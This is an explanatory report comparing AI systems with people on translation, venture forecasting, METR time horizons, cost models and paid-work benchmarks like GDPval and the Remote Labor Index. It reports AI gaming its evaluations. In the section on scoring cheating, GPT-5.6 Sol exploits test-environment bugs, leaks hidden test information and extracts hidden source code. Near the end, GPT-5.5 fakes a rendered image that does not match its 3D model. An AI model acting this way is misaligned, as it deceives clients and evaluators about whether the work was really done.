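To test whether raters had a real preference, the researchers dropped the ties and calculated how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. When raters judged the meaning of single sentences, they chose the human translation 86 times out of 189, and a coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. When they judged the meaning of whole articles, they chose it 104 times out of 178, and the chance fell below 5%. Raters also significantly preferred the English in the human translations, for both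 single sentences and whole articles.

One article about a phone app shows why it matters whether raters see single sentences or the whole text. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one of these sentences alone has little reason to object, but anyone reading the whole article would be unsure whether the names referred to the same app.

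Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that only half of the Chinese test set was originally written in Chinese. The rest was English news that translators had put into Chinese for the competition, so Microsoft's system was translating it back. This is a problem because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. By one measure, the original Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary than the translated Chinese.

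Toral's team asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human translation and the machine translations from Microsoft and Google. The raters saw sentences in order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences for context. The team converted 6,675 pairwise judgements into scores, much as a rating system scores players from their wins and losses.

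| Texts and raters | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes, human ahead |
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese, professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes, human ahead |
| Originally Chinese, language-technology researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, although neither group agreed much. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the professionals scored 0.25 and the researchers 0.13.

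Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed Microsoft's own ratings, excluding texts originally written in English and keeping only those originally written in Chinese. In that subset, the human translation scored significantly higher. This is the most damaging finding for the parity claim, because it changes only which texts are counted and keeps Microsoft's raters, rating slider and isolated sentences.

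Showing raters whole articles also reversed the result, at least for meaning, since the professionals in Läubli and colleagues' study had found no significant difference on single sentences. Using professional raters made the gap clearer but wasn't always enough to reveal it. The number of ratings may explain why crowd workers detected a difference in isolated Chinese sentences and professionals didn't. Microsoft had collected more than 25,000 ratings across all the translations it tested, while the professionals' result rested on 189 choices. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so "no significant difference" is a weak definition of parity.

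The two groups of critics worked together on the 2020 study, in which a bilingual co-author counted errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The co-author found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the professional translator's. The team had also bought a second professional translation, which had been heavily edited for fluency. It had errors in 103 sentences, mostly missing words. When professional raters compared whole articles, 50% preferred this second translation for how it conveyed the meaning and 41% preferred the machine's, a difference that was not significant. If Microsoft had hired the agency that produced the second translation, its claim of parity in meaning would have held up in a test with professional raters, whole articles and original Chinese texts.

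These studies used few raters, one language pair and only news texts, but Läubli and colleagues could also point to a larger case at WMT. In 2018, an English-to-Czech system scored significantly higher than the human translation. In 2019, the organisers switched to texts originally written in English and showed raters the surrounding document, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system.

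Even so, people may no longer translate better. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT campaigns in which annotators marked individual errors. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best system outscored it in all three. By 2025, the competition was using professional annotators and providing source texts as whole documents, according to Kocmi (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

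The human translations still varied in quality, however. The exception in 2023 was Chinese to English, the direction of Microsoft's claim, where the human translation ranked 12th out of 16. Annotators found at least one error in 87% of its segments, compared with 19% for the best human translation across all the campaigns. Programs that ranked above the Chinese-to-English translator were therefore being compared with poor work. The 2024 results are good evidence that machines had overtaken the translators WMT relied on, but weaker evidence that they had overtaken good specialists.

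### Managers and investors against AI at forecasting

Choosing which new ventures to back looks much more like business than translating isolated sentences does. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a working draft, compares people and language models at this task. Both forecast which of 30 American technology projects, then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise the most. All the forecasts were made between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone knew the results. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the results.

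Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. The researchers ranked the projects by how often the model picked them. They also recruited online 368 people with managerial experience and kept 346 after removing those who failed attention checks or appeared to have used AI. Each manager made only three comparisons of the same kind, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors, all current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme with experience in fields such as banking or venture capital, ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera.

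The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. The last column below converts each correlation into a typical error, the root mean square of d.

| Forecaster | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
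| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 6 places |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 11 places |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12 places |
| Random order | 0 | 12 places |

Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini wasn't just one model that got lucky. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order. The draft gives two figures for the best investor, 67% in the results and roughly 60% elsewhere.

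The comparison with the managers doesn't show how well a single manager could rank all the ventures, because each saw only six of them. The figure of 0.19 combines the snap judgements of hundreds of people, who each received $7.50 and a small chance of a bonus. A manager deciding where to invest her firm's money would presumably try harder.

The investors ranked the whole field, but three people are too few to show much about a profession. Gemini's lead over the best of them narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, compared with the best of three people, and the top score in a larger group is more likely to be inflated by luck. The models averaged about 0.51, only slightly above the best investor. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows who the world's best strategic forecaster is, so the models could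 not be tested against a recognized champion, as chess computers were against Kasparov.

The managers did much better on another measure. Their top five picks raised 85% as much money as the actual top five. The best investor's picks raised 50% as much, and the better models' picks more than 83%. The projects raised from $10 to $481,926 each, so spotting the few big successes mattered far more than ordering the failures correctly. The managers ranked the field badly overall but did about as well as leading models at picking the biggest successes, which is what an investor cares about most.

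The people and the AI models all worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the project pages. The summaries left out the product's name, the rewards for backers, comments and the money raised so far. They also left out pictures, partly so that models with weak image recognition wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Using the same summaries makes the test fair in one sense, but they lack much of the information an experienced investor would use. An investor could normally watch the demonstration video, try a prototype, phone a former colleague of the founder, or ask why the battery lasts twice as long as anyone else's.

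The tournament is good evidence that leading models can predict crowdfunding totals from a short written description, and that they do so better than a crowd of lightly paid managers when judged on the whole ranking. It is much weaker evidence about choosing acquisitions or running a new product, where competitors respond and results depend on how well the firm carries out its plan.

### Which system counts as AI

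Microsoft's record-setting translator of 2018 combined nine systems and used another program to choose among their suggestions. The translator that Microsoft offered the public scored 56.0 on the same test, 13 points lower. A customer who read that Microsoft's AI had reached human parity and then went to the company's website would have got a system well below that level.

"AI" could also mean all machines together, as in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. This is reasonable if the firm knows in advance which program to use for each task, but misleading if someone picks the best programs after seeing the results. In the venture study, the models' rankings on a second batch of 26 projects had a correlation of only 0.54 with their rankings on the first. A firm that used the first ranking to choose a model would have had some guidance, but it could not have been sure that the same model would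 do best again.

Combining forecasts doesn't necessarily improve them. Pooling the forecasts of all the language models gave a worse ranking than Gemini's alone. An average of Gemini's ranking and the best investor's also had a lower correlation with the results (0.67) than Gemini's ranking alone (0.74). A person who discussed the projects with the model might have improved on this mechanical average, but a test that includes human help measures the person and the model together, so a good result wouldn't show that AI alone outperforms people.

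The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the model. In the venture tournament, the researchers' procedure broke the models' task of ranking 30 projects into 870 small questions and added up the answers, while the investors had to sort a stack of paper themselves.

ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, gives a more striking example. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched, 3 September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long session.

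The two scores are 37 points apart. According to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model of that name scored 30.16% in July, 32.5 points below Astra on the Standard harness, so changing the harness made more difference than changing the model. The foundation has said it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and it treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. That is the right score for comparing models, but a business that buys Astra with OpenAI's software may get something closer to the system that scored 99.9%. A claim about business applications can therefore fairly use the higher figure, as long as it attributes the score to the model and its software together.

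The foundation gives the human score as 100%, meaning that people can solve all the environments. That could be true even if nobody solved all of them. Suppose ten people each try ten environments, and each person fails at a different one. The group has solved 100% of the environments and the average person has solved 90%, but there is no environment that all ten people solved. In this invented example, an AI that scored 99.9% would beat the average person and fall just short of the group, while one that scored 62.7% would lose to both.

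## What counts as outperforming: quality, reliability and cost

Two managers could test the same employees against the same AI system, with the same tools, and still disagree about which performed better, because "outperforms" can mean that the AI's work is better, that more of it is good enough to use, that it is finished sooner or that it costs less.

Suppose a market-research firm needs ten reports on its clients' competitors. An analyst takes a day to write each one, at a cost of $400, and every report scores 80 out of 100 for quality. An AI system takes ten minutes and costs $5 per report. Nine of its reports score 90, but the tenth scores zero because it wrongly says a healthy company is bankrupt. The AI's average score is 81, so it beats the analyst on average quality, speed and price. But it is less reliable, because the firm can use all ten of the analyst's reports and only nine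 of the AI's, and someone has to check the AI's reports to find out which nine.

A system can also produce good answers but cost more than most businesses would pay for them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) mention in *The Price of Progress* that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

The value of bᵢ in the formula for AI supremacy can depend on what "outperforms" means. In the AI Impacts surveys, machines must be both better and cheaper, but the definition of AI supremacy doesn't specify whether they must be better, cheaper or both. Many tests measure only quality, for instance by having graders judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a person's.

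### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of reliability comes from METR, a research organisation that tests leading AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take, so the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

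The researchers began by assembling 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. The tasks include picking out a certain type of file from a list of four (3 seconds) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). They collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with an average of about five years' experience. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. One very slow person affects this less than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

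Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt. For tasks with a range of possible scores, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance, so every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use when rearranged to give the odds of success:

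p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is 1, so p is 50%. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

A two-hour horizon doesn't show that AI outperforms people on two-hour tasks, because the method ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for their human testers, as if they were models, it was only about 90 minutes. OpenAI's o3 had a longer horizon, 110 minutes, but the researchers think the human figure is artificially low because their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and switch to a task where they expected to earn more.

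The human times also depend on how well people know the job. In a small test on real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

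An AI with a 50% success rate may succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a firm could tell these groups apart in advance, it would give the first to the AI and the second to its staff. Otherwise, it would have to check all of the AI's work.

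### From 50% to 99%

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the slope of the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so:

(289 / 27)^β = 4

β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) ≈ 0.585

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and the matching task length is:

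t = 289 minutes / 99^(1/0.585) ≈ 7 seconds

| Success rate | Task length on the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The 99% figure, which is for a 2025 model, illustrates the shape of the curve but is not a reliable measurement. Kwa and colleagues say their data can't give a confident figure even for 95%. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and faulty tasks would affect the result much more. If one task in every hundred had broken scoring, even a perfect system would appear to succeed only 99% of the time.

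The answer also depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an AI system might have a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need to do the task. If its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, its success rate would then halve with every additional 289 minutes of task length, and its 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes instead of 7 seconds. This curve seems to fit Opus 4.5 badly, since it puts the 80% horizon at 93 minutes and METR's estimate was 27. But although the two curves have the same 50% horizon, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than 30.

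*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data for a later set of 228 tasks. It finds that human working time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls in that range, though it was estimated on the older set of tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) re-estimated horizons on a larger set in January, the 50% horizon rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5.

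Low reliability may be temporary. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but had grown just as fast, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Opus 4.5's gap was wider, at nearly 11 times. If horizons keep growing at that pace and the slope stays the same, raising the success rate on five-hour tasks from Opus 4.5's 50% to 80% would take about 3.4 doublings, or two years. It would take about 14 months if horizons doubled every four months, a pace that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes as possible for 2024. By the same arithmetic, reaching 99% would take more than 11 doublings, or between four and seven years, though this estimate is subject to the same doubts as the 99% figure.

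Most business work also differs from these tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, don't involve dealing with anyone else, and rarely make a single mistake costly to the result. Among tasks of the same length, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the "messier" ones, which had more of the complications of real work. In other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer, METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed in length, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also reports that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be too badly written for a colleague to maintain, so a reliability score based on tests may overstate quality.

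### How the scoring of cheating changes the result

In June, METR (2026) published three values for the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol included code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

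| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the upper limit in the second row exceeds five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

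Counting cheating as failure is probably the best choice for a business, because a customer who orders a working program and gets one that only passes the tests has not received what they paid for. But this method may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the same model might be more reliable in an office that words its instructions differently.

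Newer figures are scarce. As of August 2026, the last model METR had added to its public chart was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in May. METR also added a warning that month that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Our latest work*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its general index of AI capabilities.

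### When an unreliable system saves money

An AI system that often fails can still be the cheaper choice. Suppose a person costs H to do a task, an AI attempt costs c and checking the result costs r. The AI succeeds with probability p, and when it fails, the person does the task after all. The firm always pays for the attempt and the check, and it pays H in the share of cases where the AI fails. The expected cost is:

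c + r + (1 − p)H

This is less than H, the cost of using the person from the start, if:

p > (c + r) / H

If the person costs $100 per task, the AI's attempt costs $2 and checking its work costs $30, the AI must succeed more than 32% of the time to save money. If checking costs $70, it must succeed more than 72% of the time. An AI that succeeds half the time would save $18 per task in the first case and lose $22 in the second, although the quality of its work is the same in both.

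Opus 4.5's curve puts p, the success rate, at about 71.5% for a one-hour task. If an hour of a programmer's time costs $100, the firm would save $39.50 per task with the $30 check and lose 50 cents per task with the $70 check. These results would apply only if the firm's own tasks were as tidy as METR's.

The same condition applies to staff time. If a task takes an employee an hour and checking the AI's attempt takes half an hour, the AI saves staff time only if more than half of its attempts succeed. Even a program that finishes in five minutes can therefore slow an office down if it fails too often. If there is a deadline, the AI's running time counts as well.

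All this assumes that the check catches every failure. It also assumes that the check never rejects good work and that a failed attempt doesn't make the person's job harder or easier. If the check misses a share m of failures, and each missed failure costs the firm L, the average cost of a failure after checking is:

F = (1 − m)H + mL

AI then saves money only if:

p > 1 − (H − c − r) / F

Suppose the $30 check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $2,000 in refunds and repairs. F is then $290, and the required success rate rises from 32% to 77%. With a $70 check that missed only one failure in a hundred, the required rate would be 76%, so the more expensive check would be about as good value. With no check at all, the AI would have to succeed more than 95% of the time, or more than 99.5% if each failure cost $20,000.

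An automatic test is usually the cheapest check, but it can miss failures, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows. A model that exploits the test passes whether or not its work is good. A firm that relied on such tests alone could record a high success rate and still lose money.

### Falling prices

The remaining cost, c, depends on how many tokens the AI uses and the price per token. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and suppliers charge for them by the million. If the price per token halves but a new model uses three times as many tokens to finish the same job, the job costs 50% more.

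The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold but the cost fell about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. Someone who compared only token prices would have thought that AI had become more expensive.

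Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating what it costs to run whole tests of science, mathematics and software repair. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available price, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. That cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value, and by a little more than half that factor among all models.

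They also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were bigger and did more reasoning. A customer who always buys the best model therefore pays more each year, even though last year's quality becomes much cheaper. The first AI system to outperform people at a task could be too expensive to use for it, though perhaps not for long.

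Estimates based on price per token alone vary more widely. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price of matching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the test. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It combined 21,024 list prices with a scale of model capability built from test scores, and estimated that the price of a token from an equally capable model fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. The estimated price did not fall at all in the last seven months of that period.

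A 40% fall divides the price by only 1.7. But Zhu's estimate covers the whole range of models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues track the models that offer the best value and account for how many tokens each one uses. The two estimates also cover different periods. Both could be right, and a firm that switches to the best offer every few months would see a bigger fall than one that doesn't.

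In a November revision, Zhu withdrew an August 2026 result on the price of a completed task. Three versions of the calculation, each covering different months, gave annual changes of about +36%, +120% and −38%, and the margin of error for each included both a rise and a fall. The main problem was that the data supplier had counted tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate and can't test it. There is good evidence that reaching a fixed test score has become much cheaper, but it doesn't establish how fast the price of finished commercial work is falling.

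Longer tasks could be an exception to the fall in costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether costs have grown along with the length of the tasks that AI can do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this by calculating an "affordable" time horizon, which counts a success only if the AI's cost stays below a set fraction of the human cost. Progress was just as fast with limits from a quarter of the human cost down to a thirty-second. Redwood acknowledges a selection effect, since models complete few long tasks and probably succeed at the cheap ones. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that longer horizons have come simply from spending more.

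At a thirty-second of the price of a $100 job, an AI attempt costs about $3, and checking it is likely to cost far more. If an attempt costs $40 and a check $30, a tenfold fall in the cost of the attempt lowers the required success rate from 70% to 34%. If an attempt costs $2 and a check $70, the same fall lowers it only from 72% to 70.2%, and the firm would gain much more from cheaper checking.

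## Tests built from paid work

To compare AI with people across business, researchers have to compile their own list of applications, because no ready-made list exists. They usually start from an official catalogue of jobs or from projects that clients have already paid for.

### O\*NET and exposure ratings

The usual catalogue is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations. According to *LABOR-LLM* (2024), each entry lists an occupation's tasks, skills, knowledge and tools. Surveys add ratings of each task's relevance, importance and frequency.

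A task in O\*NET is a one-line description, such as "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests." To test an AI system on that task, a designer has to add a network with weaknesses in it, instructions, and a standard for judging the system's report. One designer's network might be far easier to break into than another's, so two research groups could start from the same O\*NET task and get opposite results.

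The database also has gaps. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval* that 47 catch-all categories, such as "Teachers and Instructors, All Other", contained no tasks. When a task had no frequency rating, they had to use the occupation's average. Jobs also change. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) reports that advertisements for computer research scientists increasingly mention machine learning and data mining.

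Early research on AI and jobs often relied on O\*NET without having AI do any of the tasks. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had people and GPT-4 rate how "exposed" work was to language models, meaning roughly whether a model could speed it up or do it. They gave the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. People and GPT-4 largely agreed on which occupations were exposed, which shows only that they had similar expectations. Eloundou and colleagues themselves had doubts about the method, because a task may contain smaller steps, some much easier to automate than others, or depend on an earlier task that a machine can't do.

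An exposure study of an insurance office might conclude that AI could help with 80% of its tasks. That would not show that AI outperforms the staff at those tasks, because nobody has compared AI's work with theirs.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI models with human workers. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance and health care. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. To identify these, they had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings, and kept occupations that were at least 60% digital. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

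An occupation could pass this filter even if 40% of its weighted tasks didn't involve a computer. GDPval would then cover only the computer-based part of the job, because its designers also checked that each request mainly involved computer work.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks modelled on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files to work from, and the finished product an expert made in response. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The AI gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must look up certain World Health Organization standards online and return a spreadsheet.

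At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, but the published scores come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation. OpenAI says a task takes an expert seven hours on average.

GDPval's 220 tasks touch 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad activities (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks (14%). Patwardhan and colleagues' claim that GDPval covers most of the work activities in these occupations is therefore true only of the broad categories. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remote Labor Index* that even O\*NET's most detailed list of activities includes items such as "Read materials to determine needed actions". Almost any office task would cover that item.

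Other experts in the same occupation graded the results. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the AI's work as good as the human's or better.

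The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When OpenAI asked further experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker than the human's in just under half. Many of GPT-5's losses therefore involved work that an employer could have used.

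When OpenAI launched these tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win-or-tie rate, 47.6%. The paper also says that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit this figure. GPT-5 scored 39.0%, which the paper labels a win rate, so it may leave out ties. OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it tested its own models alongside its competitors', although a competitor's model came first.

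The newest official scores that Brand and Burnham found in February 2026 were much higher:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 50% | 21% | 71% |

Ties don't count towards AI supremacy. If "most" means more than half, GPT-5.2 Pro meets that standard on this set of tasks and GPT-5.2 narrowly misses it, although their win-or-tie rates are only three percentage points apart.

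Some of GDPval's tasks have become easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can search the web may now find out what happened. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval on the public tasks, but its AI judge compares models only with each other, not with the human work, so the scores can't show whether AI outperforms people.

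### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, built their test from jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. These freelancers had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours on the site. The researchers collected 550 projects from them, paying an average of $41 for a sample of past work, and later added some projects from other sources. After checking and cleaning the projects, they had 240 for the final test.

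Each project includes a brief, any files the freelancer worked from, and the freelancer's finished work. In one, a designer has to make five short animations and 3D models of a pair of earbuds from a few pictures. In another, the client wants a web game in which players merge falling objects. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, but half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200.

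Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. A project counts as automated if the AI's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional left out something minor, the evaluators forgive the AI for a similar omission. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed scoring checklists but found them inadequate, because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

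The researchers report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They examined every piece of AI work that evaluators had accepted, and they looked again at 50 random projects and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

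At launch in October 2025, the highest automation rate was 2.5%, from an AI agent called Manus. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. The projects Manus completed successfully were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total, so it tended to succeed at the cheaper ones. Across all the systems, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI work and missing parts in 36%. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mainly audio and image work, written reports, and code for interactive charts.

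About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave new results, with Scale's staff running the human evaluations. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists Fable 5's score as 16.1%. These rates include ties, so the share of projects on which Fable 5 outperformed the professional is the same or lower.

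The models also had a far better setup than those tested at launch. Each could work on a project for up to 24 hours, whereas the original computer-use setup had a default limit of one hour. The new setup included more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised the work until the first improved it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the models alone, but the better setup can't explain all of it. According to Brand and Burnham, the testers had already extended the time limit and added software before they tested Opus 4.5, which scored only 4%.

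The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and the picture didn't match its 3D model. An evaluator can discover the mismatch only by opening the 3D file, and AI judges are still bad at operating 3D software.

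### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

OpenAI and the Remote Labor Index both compared GPT-5's work with that of paid professionals, within a few months of each other. From these results, a newspaper could have reported either that GPT-5 was catching up with experts or that it could do almost nothing a client would pay for.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tasks that experts wrote for the test | Mostly past freelance jobs |
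| Usual kind of work | Research and writing | Design, video, audio, 3D models, architecture |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Text and office documents | Images, video and other media files |
| Human work | Unlabelled | Labelled as the reference |
| Pass rule | An expert ranks the AI's work at least as high | Most evaluators think a client would accept it and that it is as good |
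| GPT-5 at launch | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The type of work is probably the main reason for the difference. GPT-5 could write a memo and read it back, but it was much worse at making a video and noticing that the pictures didn't match the voice-over. Results also varied by type of work in GDPval, where GPT-5 did better than its rivals on plain text and Claude did better on documents, spreadsheets and slides.

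Mazeika and colleagues widened this difference when they chose their tasks. They left out content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects and including them "would not provide much information". That makes sense if the purpose is to measure progress on hard work, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how much remote work AI can do. If writing made up a fifth of all remote work and AI passed half of it, adding it back would raise Fable 5's score from 15.8% to 22.6%.

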